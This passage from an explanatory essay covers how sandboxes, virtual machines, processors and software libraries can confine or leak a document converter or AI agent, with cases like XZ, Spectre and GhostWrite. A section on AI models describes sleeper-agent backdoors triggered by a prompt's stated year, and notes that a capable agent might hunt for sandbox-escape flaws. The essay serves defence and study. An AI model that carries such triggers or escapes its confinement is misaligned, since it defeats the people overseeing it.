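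Going through the Gofer slows file access. Young and colleagues found that opening and closing a file on the host took 216 times as long in gVisor as in an ordinary container (518 microseconds compared with 2.4). A converter that opens a hundred files per document would lose only a twentieth of a second, but a job that opens 200,000 small files would take nearly two minutes longer. They also found that large downloads took 2.8 times as long. Some of these delays may have shrunk since 2019. gVisor's *Performance Guide* separates structural overhead, which comes from having the extra layer, from the overhead of a young implementation that its developers are still improving, such as the network code.

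A virtual machine goes further and gives the program its own complete operating system on simulated hardware. Amazon's Firecracker creates small virtual machines, called microVMs, to run customers' code. When the converter opens a file in a microVM, the guest kernel handles the request itself, looking for the file on a virtual disk that holds only the converter and the current upload. The Firecracker process on the host receives only requests for numbered disk blocks, which don't include file names.

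An attacker who takes full control of the guest kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To get out, they need a flaw in the Firecracker process, in KVM (the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines) or in the processor. Firecracker's engineers kept the Firecracker process small. It simulates seven devices, whereas the general-purpose program QEMU simulates more than 40. A launcher called the jailer also removes most of the Firecracker process's rights before it starts.

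According to the developers' own figures, given in *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (2020), a microVM starts running its application within 125 milliseconds and needs less than 5 MB of memory beyond what the guest uses, and one host can start 150 microVMs per second. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) reports a much longer start-up time of 2.4 seconds because it measures the time until a container is running, not just the machine's boot. The table takes its start-up times from *Goldilocks Isolation* and its host kernel figures from Anjali and colleagues.

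| | Docker container | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What handles the "open" call | The host's kernel | The Sentry, helped by the Gofer | The guest's kernel |
| What an attacker must defeat | The host's kernel | The Sentry, then the host's kernel | KVM, the processor, or the Firecracker process and its jail |
| System calls to the host allowed, of about 350 | All but 44 | 53 | 36 |
| Lines of host kernel code run in tests | 90,595 | 91,161 | 77,392 |
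| Full start-up | 0.57 s | 0.68 s | 2.4 s |

A program with no sandbox ran only 63,163 lines of kernel code in the same tests, so each of these sandboxes, surprisingly, made the host's kernel do more varied work. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer measured the attack surface by the calls each system makes to the host, and similarly found that gVisor and its relatives scored worse than ordinary containers. They concluded that any security advantage over containers must come from having several layers.

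But both measurements used harmless programs. A hijacked converter can make any call the sandbox allows, including ones that no normal document would trigger, so the limit of 53 calls is probably a better guide to an attacker's chances than the number of lines of code an ordinary workload uses. The measurements do show that the first kernel stays in the TCB after a second is added, though the second makes it harder to reach.

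Even the slowest option is fast enough for the document company to start a new microVM for every upload and delete it afterwards. This also closes the first leak on Lampson's list, because no memory survives from one customer's contract to the next.

### Confinement by changing the code

All of these sandboxes depend on the processor to keep programs' memory separate. Software fault isolation instead does this with extra instructions in the program itself. Wahbe and colleagues introduced it in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (1993) for programs that load someone else's module into their own memory and call it so often that putting it in a separate process would be slow.

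Suppose the module may write only to a segment of 2^24 bytes (16 MB) that starts at address 0x2A000000. Addresses have eight hexadecimal digits, so every address in the segment begins with 2A and the other six digits give the position inside it. If the module tries to write to the host program's memory at 0x7F001234, two inserted instructions first change the address:

0x7F001234 AND 0x00FFFFFF = 0x00001234

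0x00001234 OR 0x2A000000 = 0x2A001234

The first instruction clears the top two digits and the second sets them to 2A. The write then goes to the module's own segment, where it may corrupt the module's data but nothing else. An address already in the segment, such as 0x2A005678, stays the same.

A malicious module might try to jump straight to a write, skipping the two inserted instructions that keep the address inside the module's segment. To guard against this, Wahbe and colleagues reserved a register that only the inserted instructions may change, and made every write take its address from there. A module that jumps straight to the write therefore still writes inside its segment. The same method restricts jumps, so the module can't run code elsewhere in memory. The extra instructions slowed programs by about 4% on average.

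The user doesn't have to trust whoever inserted the instructions, because a small verifier can scan the finished machine code and reject it if any write or jump lacks its protection. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, since the verifier checks how the code is written rather than what it does.

The lower-overhead version leaves reads unprotected because programs read memory far more often than they write it. It stops a module from damaging the host program but not from reading its secrets. Goldberg and colleagues pointed out that the method also doesn't address system calls, which were the sole focus of Janus.

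Google's Native Client, a system for running downloaded machine code in the Chrome browser, combined the two ideas. Its inner sandbox confined the code to a region of memory and checked the instructions before running them, and its outer sandbox restricted system calls. Instructions on Intel processors vary in length, so a jump into the middle of one can make the processor execute an instruction that the inner sandbox had not checked. Native Client therefore allowed computed jumps only to 32-byte boundaries and let no instruction cross one. Developers had to build their programs with special tools that followed these rules.

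In 2017 Google announced that it would replace Native Client with WebAssembly, a portable program format that all the major browsers run. A WebAssembly module addresses its memory as a row of bytes numbered from zero. The engine that runs the module adds the real starting address and stops the module if a number is too large, so the module can't refer to memory outside that row. It can't make system calls either, and the only outside functions it can call are those its host provides. If the document company had a WebAssembly version of the converter, it could provide only two functions, one for reading the upload and one for writing the PDF, and the converter would have no way to open the password file.

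In *Not So Fast* (2019), Jangda and colleagues ran a standard set of programs and found WebAssembly on average 45% slower than ordinary machine code in Firefox and 55% slower in Chrome. WebAssembly also has a bigger TCB. The engine translates each module into machine code, and a mistake in that translation can open the sandbox, so users have to trust a large and complicated program, whereas Wahbe and colleagues needed only a small verifier. Closed-source programs are also harder to sandbox this way because usually only the vendor can produce the WebAssembly version. Developers can more easily use the format for single libraries inside programs they build themselves.

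### What no monitor can enforce

Janus and the Sentry both decide on each request as it comes. Fred Schneider worked out what such a monitor can achieve at best in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). The monitor in Schneider's analysis sees the steps a program takes and can stop the program before the next one, but it doesn't analyse the program's code or predict what it will do. It can enforce a policy only if three things are true:

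- One run of the program is enough to judge whether that run obeys the policy.
- Nothing the program does later can make up for a violation.
- Every violation happens at some definite step, so the monitor doesn't have to wait forever to be sure.

Computer scientists call policies of this kind safety properties. One example is "the converter never opens the password file". Another is "the converter sends nothing over the network after it has read a document", which a monitor can enforce by recording only whether the converter has read a document yet. "The converter eventually finishes every document" is not a safety property, because the PDF might still arrive however long a customer has waited. Adding a 60-second deadline would make it one.

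The policy "this data never leaks" fails the first condition, as Lampson's leak through the bill shows. A reported page count of 12 is harmless if the document has 12 pages, but it is a leak if the converter picked the number to encode part of a contract. The monitor receives the same 12 in both cases. Telling them apart requires knowing what the converter would have reported if the secret text had been different.

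A definition of not leaking therefore has to compare runs. If x stands for the inputs an outsider may know, and s₁ and s₂ are any two possible secrets, then

what the outsider sees with (x, s₁) = what the outsider sees with (x, s₂)

The monitor observes only one of these runs. The definition is also strict. It rules out even an accurate page count, which reveals something about a secret document, so the company has to specify which facts it is willing to disclose.

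Engineers usually respond by enforcing a stricter rule that is a safety property. If the converter may send nothing after reading a document, it can't leak the document over the network. The rule also blocks harmless messages, but the converter doesn't need to send any. An agent that has to ask the customer for a better scan after reading a damaged file can't do its job under this rule. If engineers allow that message, they again need to know what it contains.

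Schneider's limit applies to monitors that can only watch a program and stop it. In *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (2010), Devriese and Piessens run the program twice, once with the real secrets and once with dummy values, and let outsiders see only the output of the run with dummy values. The secrets then can't affect what outsiders read, although they may affect its timing. This would work for the page count only if the vendor accepted a bill based on a dummy document.

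### How sandboxes fail

A flaw in a shared layer is the most direct way out of a sandbox. How much it exposes depends on who else shares the layer. At one time, according to Anjali and colleagues, Microsoft's Azure ran small programs from several customers in separate containers on one kernel, while Amazon gave each customer separate virtual machines. A single kernel bug could have let one customer reach another on Azure, but not on Amazon. The Java language was designed to run downloaded programs safely, but Krzyzanowski describes more than twenty years of bugs in its sandbox, including memory errors in the supporting library, which was written in C, a less safe language. Processors are also a shared layer with flaws, and a capable AI agent may be able to search for any of these flaws itself.

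For this reason, official advice treats a container as a weaker boundary than a virtual machine. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, notes that a kernel usually has a larger attack surface than the software that runs virtual machines, and that designers can use containers and virtual machines together. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends using physical or virtual machines to isolate containers. The document company can follow this advice by putting the converter's container in a virtual machine that holds nothing else of value.

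Sandboxes also fail when someone misconfigures them. Docker can start a container in privileged mode, which switches off most of the isolation, and an administrator may do this to get a program working and then forget about it. CISA's *Security Guidance for 5G Cloud Infrastructures Part II* (2021), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the National Security Agency, tells operators to restrict such containers. In Nextgov's *NSA, CISA Say Industry Should Use Attestation Technology to Secure 5G Environments* (2021), the agencies describe a process escaping from its container to the host as a threat operators must address. HTN's *How to use a cloud service securely* quotes a researcher at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that most security incidents the centre sees in the cloud "boil down to configuration issues".

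Configuration errors are easier to find than kernel flaws because the company can run its own test program in place of the converter and repeat the test after every change to the server.

A sandbox can also work perfectly but enforce a policy that allows too much. Wang and Zheng give the example of an agent that is allowed to contact one AI company's server because it needs that company's model. An attacker may be able to receive data through the same server, and a rule that checks only the address will not block it. The document company would have this problem if it let the converter save PDFs to a large cloud storage service, where anyone can open an account. A narrower rule could allow uploads only to the company's own folder, but to enforce it, the sandbox has to read the request inside the encrypted connection. The confined program must therefore accept the sandbox's own certificate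 in place of the server's.

Even the converter's narrow policy leaves one such opening, because the converter has to produce a PDF. A hijacked converter could use only system calls that the policy allows and still write a PDF that attacks the program an employee opens it with. The company therefore has to treat the finished file as untrusted and open it in a sandbox too.

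## What limits the harm from hardware and firmware that cannot be inspected?

Even when the converter runs alone in a microVM, it relies on the processor to keep its memory separate from the rest of the server's. Engineers can't put the processor in a sandbox, because it enforces the sandbox. The processor is also an opaque component. A modern design has millions of lines of code, and *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues, 2019) calls it an unsolved problem to check that such a design works correctly. The network card, disks and motherboard add firmware, which is software that a manufacturer builds into a device.

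### The program inside the processor

Microcode is a layer of instructions inside the processor that carries out a program's more complicated instructions. The processor's circuits directly decode simple instructions, such as addition. For a complicated one, the processor looks up a series of smaller steps in read-only memory on the chip and performs them in order.

Manufacturers also use microcode to repair chips they have already sold. The need became obvious in 1994, when Intel's Pentium turned out to divide some numbers wrongly. An update works in four steps:

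1. When the computer starts, its firmware or operating system passes the update to the processor.
2. The processor checks the manufacturer's digital signature and copies the update into a small working memory.
3. It sets special registers, each of which holds one address in the read-only memory.
4. Whenever the processor reaches one of those addresses, it runs the replacement steps instead.

The working memory loses its contents at every reset, so the computer has to load the update again each time it starts.

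Intel has signed its microcode updates since 1995, but AMD added strong protection only in 2011. Koppe and colleagues therefore studied two older AMD designs, which accepted updates from anyone. They had no documentation, so they worked out the microcode's format by loading trial updates and watching how the chip's behaviour changed. They then wrote some updates that monitored programs from inside the processor and others that contained backdoors, some of which a web page could trigger. They could not yet find the microcode for a given instruction. A follow-up, *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses* (2020), solved this for one of the two designs by working out how the chip arranges its read-only memory.

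Researchers could not do the same with newer updates because they could not decrypt them. The document company installs such updates without being able to read them, and it can learn from the signature only who made them.

In February 2025, Google and AMD disclosed a flaw in the signature check on AMD's microcode. The check was secure only while a certain key stayed secret, but every processor had to contain that key. Solar Designer (2025), in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, quotes Google's explanation that several generations of chips shared one key, so anyone who recovered it from a single chip could attack the others. Google's researchers produced altered microcode that the processors accepted as AMD's own. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists five generations of AMD's Zen processors as affected.

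An attacker needs administrator rights to use the flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *AMD Patches CPU Vulnerability That Could Break Confidential Computing Protections*. This makes the flaw less serious on the document company's own server, where an administrator can already read every contract. It matters more in confidential computing, where the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory to keep the cloud provider's administrators from reading it, because those administrators have the rights needed to use the flaw. Google waited 131 days after reporting the problem to AMD before announcing it, and held back the details for another month to give customers time to re-establish trust in their machines. AMD replaced the faulty part of the check, but a complete fix also requires new firmware from the computer's maker.

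### Testing a processor from outside

A buyer who can't read a processor's design can still run instructions on it and see what happens, but there are too many possible instructions to test them all. On x86, the instruction set of most PCs and servers, an instruction can be up to 15 bytes long, which gives 256^15, or about 1.3 × 10^36, combinations.

In *Breaking the x86 ISA*, Domas (2017) cut the number of instructions to test to about 100 million. The search starts with 15 zero bytes, runs them as an instruction and measures how many bytes the processor used. It then raises the last of those bytes by one and tries again. If the length or the type of error changes, the search continues from the new end of the instruction. If all 256 values of a byte bring no change, it moves back one byte. This lets it pass quickly over bytes that only hold data, such as a number to be added.

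To measure the length of an unknown instruction, Domas placed its first byte at the end of a block of executable memory and the rest in a non-executable block. If the processor reported an error at the boundary, it had tried to fetch more bytes, so Domas's tool moved the instruction back by one byte and repeated the test.

The tool compared the results with those of a disassembler, a program that translates machine code into readable instructions. If the processor runs an instruction that the disassembler doesn't recognise, the instruction is probably undocumented. Domas tested nine processors and found undocumented instructions in chips from all the major makers. Several looked like harmless duplicates or placeholders. But on one processor, which Domas did not name, an ordinary program could freeze the whole machine with a single instruction.

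The search also showed that nearly all the disassemblers gave the wrong length for certain instructions on Intel's chips, so a harmful program could look harmless to an analyst. A software fault isolation verifier has the same problem, since it must divide machine code into instructions exactly as the processor does.

A hidden instruction may also stay inactive until someone changes a setting. In *God Mode Unlocked*, Domas (2018) counted 2,752 setting bits to check on one processor. A scan for hidden instructions takes about a day, so repeating it for every bit would take seven and a half years. If the instruction needed two bits changed at once, trying all the pairs would take about 10,000 years.

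Another approach is to compare chips with each other. This suits RISC-V because several companies make their own, mostly closed, processors for the same open instruction set. In *RISCover*, Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues (2025) ran the same short, random sequences of instructions on eight processors from three makers and examined every result that differed from the majority's. They favoured instructions that rarely occur in real software. Michael Schwarz, one of the researchers, likened the method to trying the code 0000 on five hotel safes, in Michely (2024), *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU*. If only one opens, something is wrong with that safe. On the fastest chip, the researchers tested 59,205 instructions per second. The best earlier tool, which simulates the processor from its source code, reached at most 110 per second on two RISC-V designs.

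In less than a second of testing, the method found a flaw called GhostWrite in two processors from T-Head, a subsidiary of Alibaba. The flaw let an ordinary program write to any location in physical memory, bypassing the protection that keeps programs apart. The researchers also showed that it worked on a cloud provider's rental machines. Three other processors had instructions that froze them, even when run inside a Docker container.

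No microcode update can repair GhostWrite on these chips, so the only remedy is to switch off the vector unit, which performs the same calculation on many numbers at once. Linux has done so since version 6.14. Updatable microcode is one more thing the owner has to trust, but without it a fault can remain for the life of the chip. T-Head has published source code for one of the two affected processors, but Thomas and colleagues found that the chip on sale differs from it, so reading the design might not have helped.

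### Behaviour that nobody had specified

Checking a processor against its documentation won't reveal harmful behaviour that the documentation doesn't mention. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) describes such behaviour in processors from Intel, AMD and several makers of phone chips.

A processor may have to wait several hundred clock cycles for a value from main memory. To avoid idling, it predicts which way the program will go, saves a checkpoint and carries on. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results and returns to the checkpoint. The discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data, although engineers had assumed it had no effect on security. Another program can detect those traces by timing its own reads. An attacker can cause a wrong prediction that makes a non-malicious program briefly handle a secret it would otherwise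 never have accessed, then recover the secret from the timing. The leaking program does not have to be designed to leak data, unlike Lampson's confined program, which did so deliberately through a covert channel.

In tests, Kocher and colleagues read the entire memory of a victim program. A script like those in web pages also read memory from the browser that was supposed to confine it. Process separation and containers depend on the assumption that failed in these tests.

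The attack can get past a check that stops a program when an address is too large, because the processor may predict that the address is fine and read the data before the check finishes. The masking in software fault isolation avoids this weakness because it changes the address by arithmetic, without prediction. Browser makers and Linux developers have since added similar masking to sensitive reads.

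Kocher and colleagues argued that a lasting solution requires instruction sets to specify what a processor may and may not leak. Meanwhile, researchers have written formal models of these leaks to prove programs safe, and *SoK* (2021) surveys these models, but each proof covers only the leaks in its model. The document company can reduce its exposure more simply by running the converter on a separate physical machine whose memory never holds other customers' contracts.

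### Devices that read memory on their own

Network cards, graphics cards and fast disks can read and write the computer's memory without involving the processor. This saves time, but it puts every such device in the TCB. A network card with malicious firmware could copy contracts out of memory and send them out over its own connection.

An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) sits between the devices and the memory. The operating system gives it a table of the memory each device may use, and the IOMMU blocks access to the rest. For example, when the server sends a packet, the operating system gives the network card access to the memory that holds the packet and removes that access once the card has read it.

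Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues (2019), in *Thunderclap*, tested this protection with a circuit board that behaved like a working network card. On many computers the IOMMU was switched off. Most versions of Windows did not use it at all, and of the systems they examined only Apple's macOS turned it on by default. The researchers then tested systems with the IOMMU running and found three kinds of gap:

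- The IOMMU controls access in blocks of at least 4,096 bytes. A network buffer on macOS takes up 256 bytes, so a device that may read one buffer can also read whatever else is in the block.
- Some systems close access late, after the operating system has started using the memory for something else.
- macOS used one table for all devices, so each device could reach memory meant for the others.

Markettos and colleagues built a board that read private network traffic in unencrypted form and, on a Mac, gained full control of the machine. They compare the connection between devices and the kernel with the system call interface, which engineers have hardened over decades of attacks. The kernel's side of the device connection consists of thousands of drivers, whose developers mostly assumed that the hardware could be trusted.

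Apple, Microsoft and Intel responded with partial fixes. A set of Linux patches from Lu (2019) used bounce buffers, in which the kernel copies a small piece of data into a block that holds nothing else before a device may read it. Watson (2025) reports in a lecture on *Thunderclap* that the findings also led to changes in the USB 4 standard. The document company can turn on the IOMMU and encrypt contracts before they reach the network card or the disk, so those devices handle only data they can't read.

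### Checking what the machine started

Malicious firmware that runs before the operating system can switch such protections off. Measured boot records which software the computer has started. The first program to run, stored in memory that nobody can easily change, computes a hash of the next program. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the program changes. The first program sends it to a security chip, which updates a register:

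new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

Each program does the same for the next. Software can't set the register to an arbitrary value, so a malicious program can't erase its own fingerprint once the chip has recorded it.

In remote attestation, another computer requests proof of the result by sending a random number. The security chip signs that number together with the register's value, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. The document company could refuse to send contracts to any server whose value differs from the expected one.

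Attestation shows which programs started but not whether they are safe, so a flawed program with the right fingerprint passes. It also relies on the hardware that produces the report. After AMD's fix, customers could use attestation to check whether a cloud machine had it, but they still had to trust AMD's processor to report this correctly.

### Disarming a trigger without finding it

A system can also run the same calculation on parts from different makers and compare the outputs. Boeing's 777 airliner, for example, computes its flight commands on processors from Intel, Motorola and AMD. A backdoor in one make can't change the result if the others don't share the flaw and outvote it. Comparison doesn't protect secrets, though, because every processor receives the same data. It also works only when the outputs should match exactly, which rules out most work by an AI agent.

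Waksman and Sethumadhavan proposed a way to use a single untrusted part in *Silencing Hardware Backdoors* (2011). A hidden circuit that passed testing must be waiting for some signal, so they alter what the part receives until the signal can't get through. They use three methods:

1. **Resetting.** A time bomb counts clock cycles and goes off after more cycles than testers are likely to run. If the part behaved well for N cycles in testing, the system briefly cuts its power before N cycles have passed in use. The counter then starts again from zero. This fails if the part has memory that survives a loss of power.
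2. **Scrambling.** Other triggers wait for a secret value. Suppose a memory controller turns malicious when it receives a particular 64-bit value T. The system combines each value d with a random number r and sends d XOR r instead, and the same operation restores d when the data comes back. To activate the trigger, the attacker must supply T XOR r, and without knowing r has a chance of 1 in 2^64 with each value.
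3. **Reordering.** A trigger can also be a series of ordinary requests in a particular order. The system shuffles requests whose order doesn't matter and inserts dummy requests among the rest.

Scrambling is harder for a circuit that must calculate with the data. For a squaring circuit, the system can multiply the input x by a number r, send the circuit rx, and divide the result by r². Where no such transformation exists, designers can compare the outputs of two parts from different sources. These measures slowed a simulated processor by less than 1% on average.

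The circuits that reset, scramble and reorder become part of the trusted computing base (TCB), but they are small enough to check. They do not stop a backdoor that is always active or one that responds to a physical condition such as temperature. Waksman's *Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources* (2014) therefore treats disarming backdoors as one of several layers of defence.

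### The same idea for AI models

A defender can also remove undetectable backdoors from some machine-learning models. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. They start with a program P that should add and subtract numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the two answers. With n = 100, x = 20, y = 30 and u = 57, the first two answers are 77 and 73, and their sum modulo 100 is 50. The user gets the right result even if P gives the wrong answer for 20 + 30, because P never receives that input. All three answers are correct more than half the time, so repeating this with new values of u and taking the majority answer makes errors rare.

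The method for models likewise works out the answer for a suspicious input from the model's answers to other, random inputs. Each random input looks ordinary, so the model probably answers it correctly. This makes the method stronger than adding noise, which tests only inputs close to the suspicious one. The defender doesn't need the model's weights, but the correct answers must approximately follow a known kind of mathematical rule, such as a linear function or a polynomial. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

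Waksman and Sethumadhavan could scramble a memory controller's data because the controller only has to return what it stored. A language model reading a contract has to use the meaning of the text, which scrambling destroys. The document company could have another program paraphrase each upload, which would break a trigger that depends on exact words. But a trigger based on the contract's subject would still work, and the paraphrase might change the contract's terms.

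Resetting carries over better, since the company can start a new agent for every upload and erase whatever the last one stored. But a new agent can still read the date on an invoice. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. A reset would not disarm that time bomb, because the trigger is in the input.

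These methods all assume that the component behaves well on almost all ordinary inputs. A misaligned agent might misbehave without a trigger. If its goals affect how it handles everyday invoices, its answers to random inputs will be wrong in the same way, and a majority vote will select a wrong answer.

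## How does dividing a program contain a bad third-party library?

The document converter's vendor probably wrote only part of it. Programmers rarely write their own code for decompressing files, drawing fonts or decoding photographs. They use libraries, ready-made code that other people maintain, and those libraries often use further libraries. The vendor may not have read any of this code, so the converter may contain components that even its vendor doesn't understand.

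A library has all the authority of the program that loads it. When the converter starts, the operating system places the libraries in the converter's memory, and the processor treats all the instructions there alike. A font library can therefore read the contract the converter has open and make any system call the converter can. The sandbox around the converter keeps the converter and the library away from the accounting system, but it doesn't protect the contract from the library.

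### A backdoor in a compression library

XZ Utils is a free set of file compression tools. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 software packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two popular versions of Linux, used it. In late 2021, someone calling themselves Jia Tan began sending the project small, useful fixes. Over the next two years, the lead maintainer, Lasse Collin, came under sustained social pressure and Jia Tan became co-maintainer, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025). Jia Tan wrote more than 500 patches for various projects. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) concludes that it is hard, even in hindsight, to tell such a record from that of an enthusiastic honest contributor.

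XZ version 5.6.0, released on 24 February 2024, contained a backdoor aimed at sshd, the program that lets administrators log in to a server remotely. The developers of sshd had never chosen to use XZ, but Debian and several other distributors had modified sshd to notify systemd, the program that starts other programs on Linux, when sshd was ready. To send that notification, sshd loaded systemd's library, which loaded XZ's. Once inside sshd, the backdoor replaced a function that sshd uses to check login keys. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) explains that an attacker could then run commands on the server without logging in.

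Andres Freund, a software engineer, found the backdoor while looking into slow logins. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. By then the backdoored versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux. Most of the backdoor was in the public source code, disguised as test files, but the script that activated it was only in the release archives that distributors download, so someone reading the public source would not have seen it.

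### Attacks through official updates

In 2020 about 18,000 organisations installed a backdoored update to Orion, a network-monitoring product made by the American company SolarWinds. The attackers had broken into the system that compiled Orion and replaced a source file with an altered version during the build. The stored source code was unchanged, and SolarWinds signed the result as a normal update. The White House later said the attackers had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

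The largest recent case, ChainDrop, began on 4 August 2026 on npm, the registry for JavaScript packages. Attackers took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a data-storage library with about 150 million downloads a week, and added a script that runs whenever someone installs the package. The script collected passwords and access keys from the installer's machine, then used them to publish infected versions of any packages that person could publish. Likhith's *ChainDrop npm Worm* (2026) counted 2,212 infected versions across 444 packages, all published in under four hours. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) gives a lower count of over 1,300 versions, with a combined 2 billion downloads a month.

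The attackers left keyv's own code unchanged. Their attack ran during installation, so a developer who installed keyv but never used it was as exposed as one who relied on it, and a barrier around keyv in the finished program would have come too late. Programmers therefore also need to confine installation, for instance by installing packages on a machine that holds no publishing keys.

### What proof of origin leaves open

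Companies have four common ways to track third-party code. The table gives an example of what each one would have let through.

| Measure | What it establishes | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning, or installing only one exact version | The file is the same as last time | A developer who pinned XZ 5.6.0 would have kept the backdoor |
| Digital signature | Someone with the publisher's key approved the file | SolarWinds signed the altered Orion updates |
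| Software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product | Which products contain a given library | The list would have shown XZ 5.6.0 as an ordinary compression library |
| Build provenance, a signed record of how a build service made the file | Which source version the service used | The first 11 ChainDrop packages had valid provenance |

These measures establish where a file came from, but none of them examines what the code does. Provenance is the most informative, but in the keyv case the attackers used the project's own release process, so the record correctly named their change as the source. Likhith writes that provenance "cannot prove the commit was authorized" (a commit is a recorded change to the source). Mascellino (2026) describes a similar case from September in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*. In October the publishing system itself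 turned out to have a flaw. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that anyone who claimed an abandoned GitHub project name could publish to the packages that still trusted that name. GitHub says it has shipped fixes.

Proof of origin still removes some of the attacker's options. Microsoft found that many ChainDrop versions had no matching change in any public source, so a company that accepted only packages with proof of origin would have rejected them. An independent rebuild from clean source would have exposed the Orion update, and comparing XZ's release archive with its public source would have revealed the extra script. An attacker who expects these checks has to put the malicious code in the public source, where a reviewer may notice it. A bill of materials is most useful after an attack, when a company needs to find out the same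 day which of its products contain keyv 6.0.0.

Microsoft also recommends setting a minimum age for new releases. The registry withdrew keyv 6.0.0 after about 100 minutes, so waiting a day would have been enough to avoid it. That wait would not have helped against XZ, whose backdoor went unnoticed for 34 days, or against Orion, where the attackers had most of a year. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes.

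### Splitting a program by authority

A library can be bad even when its records are in order, so engineers also limit what it can reach once it is running. OpenSSH, the project that develops the login server sshd, has one of the oldest designs for this. The server needs full administrator rights for a few operations, but most of its code interprets messages from strangers on the internet, which is riskier work that needs fewer rights.

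Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split sshd into a small monitor, which keeps the rights, and a child process, which has almost none. A login then goes as follows:

1. The monitor starts the child under an otherwise unused account, in an empty folder where it can't create files. The child handles all the network traffic.
2. When the server has to prove its identity, the child sends the monitor some data to sign. The monitor returns the signature and never reveals the private key.
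3. The child passes on the user's password, and the monitor decides whether it is correct.
4. After a successful login, the monitor replaces the child with a new one that has that user's rights and no others.

The monitor keeps a list of the requests it accepts at each stage, and shuts down if it receives any other. It accepts some requests only once. An outside sandbox like Janus could not do this well, because it doesn't know whether the user has logged in. Provos and colleagues found that splitting the program contained the effects of known flaws in earlier versions of OpenSSH, including some discovered after they had split it. They noticed no loss of speed.

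Twenty years later, this split did not contain the XZ backdoor. sshd loads its libraries when it starts, before it divides itself, so the backdoor was in both the privileged monitor and the child. Privilege separation contains mistakes in the code that runs without privileges, but a library loaded into both processes also runs with the monitor's privileges. In July 2024, OpenSSH's developers wrote their own few lines of code to notify systemd, so sshd no longer needed either library.

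### One process for each website

Browsers have a harder version of the problem because they run code from many untrusted sites at once. Chrome has long split its work between a privileged browser process, which controls files and the network, and sandboxed renderer processes, which draw the pages. But one renderer could hold pages from several sites, so a hostile page that exploited a bug in an image library could read a bank page open in the same process.

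*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google locked each renderer to a single site. If a news page contains an advertisement from another site, two processes draw the page, and the browser process passes messages between them. A hostile page might also request a bank's account data as if it were loading a picture. The browser process therefore inspects the responses to such requests and withholds those it can confirm are web pages or structured data.

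Site Isolation took almost 450,000 lines of code. It increased Chrome's memory use by 9–13% and page load time by less than 2.25%. Google considered this worthwhile partly because of Spectre, an attack that doesn't depend on a bug in the browser. If a renderer holds only the attacker's own site, the attacker can steal little from it. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome isolates all sites on desktop computers but only sites where users log in on Android.

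Reis and colleagues acknowledge limits to Site Isolation. It doesn't protect images or scripts that one site loads from another, because the web has always allowed such loading. It also relies on the operating system to keep processes apart. A bad font library in the bank's own renderer can still read the bank's page.

### Isolating a single library

Firefox relies on dozens of third-party libraries to display text, pictures and video. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2020) presents RLBox, a tool that isolates such a library from the rest of the renderer, using either a separate process or software fault isolation. The first version released in Firefox used WebAssembly to confine libGraphite, which arranges letters in complicated scripts. A compression library confined this way could have decompressed data for sshd but could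 not have replaced a function in sshd itself.

Isolating a library is easier than protecting the browser from the values it returns. The browser's programmers wrote their code assuming the library could be trusted, and that code may use the library's results in hundreds of places. RLBox marks every value from the library as tainted, and the browser won't compile until a programmer has written a check for each place that uses one. Programmers can then work through a list of compiler errors instead of searching the code for every dangerous use, though they can still write a poor check. Mozilla later used the same method for a spell checker and a media library. The method takes programmers' time and slows the browser somewhat, since every call to the library has to cross the boundary.

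CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, reduces the overhead of crossing such boundaries. In an ordinary program, a pointer is just a number giving an address in memory, and code in a library can use any number as an address. CHERI replaces pointers with capabilities. Each capability contains an address, the limits of the memory area it may be used for, and permissions such as "read" or "write". The processor checks the limits and permissions at every use. A program can narrow a capability but never widen it. A hidden tag bit marks each genuine capability, and the processor clears the bit if software tampers with the contents. The converter could give its font library a capability for one font file, and the library would have no way to access the contract's location in memory.

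CHERI doubles the size of pointers, from 64 to 128 bits, and developers need to recompile their programs and sometimes change them. Users also need new processors. Arm built a prototype, Morello, in 2022. *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (Joly, ElSherei and Amar, 2020), a Microsoft study, estimated that CHERI, combined with other protections, would have stopped at least two thirds of the memory-safety flaws reported to the company in 2019. That figure covers accidental flaws. CHERI contains a library that is malicious from the start only if the programmer gives it few capabilities, and the user then relies on a processor they can't inspect to enforce those limits.

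### A kernel small enough to prove

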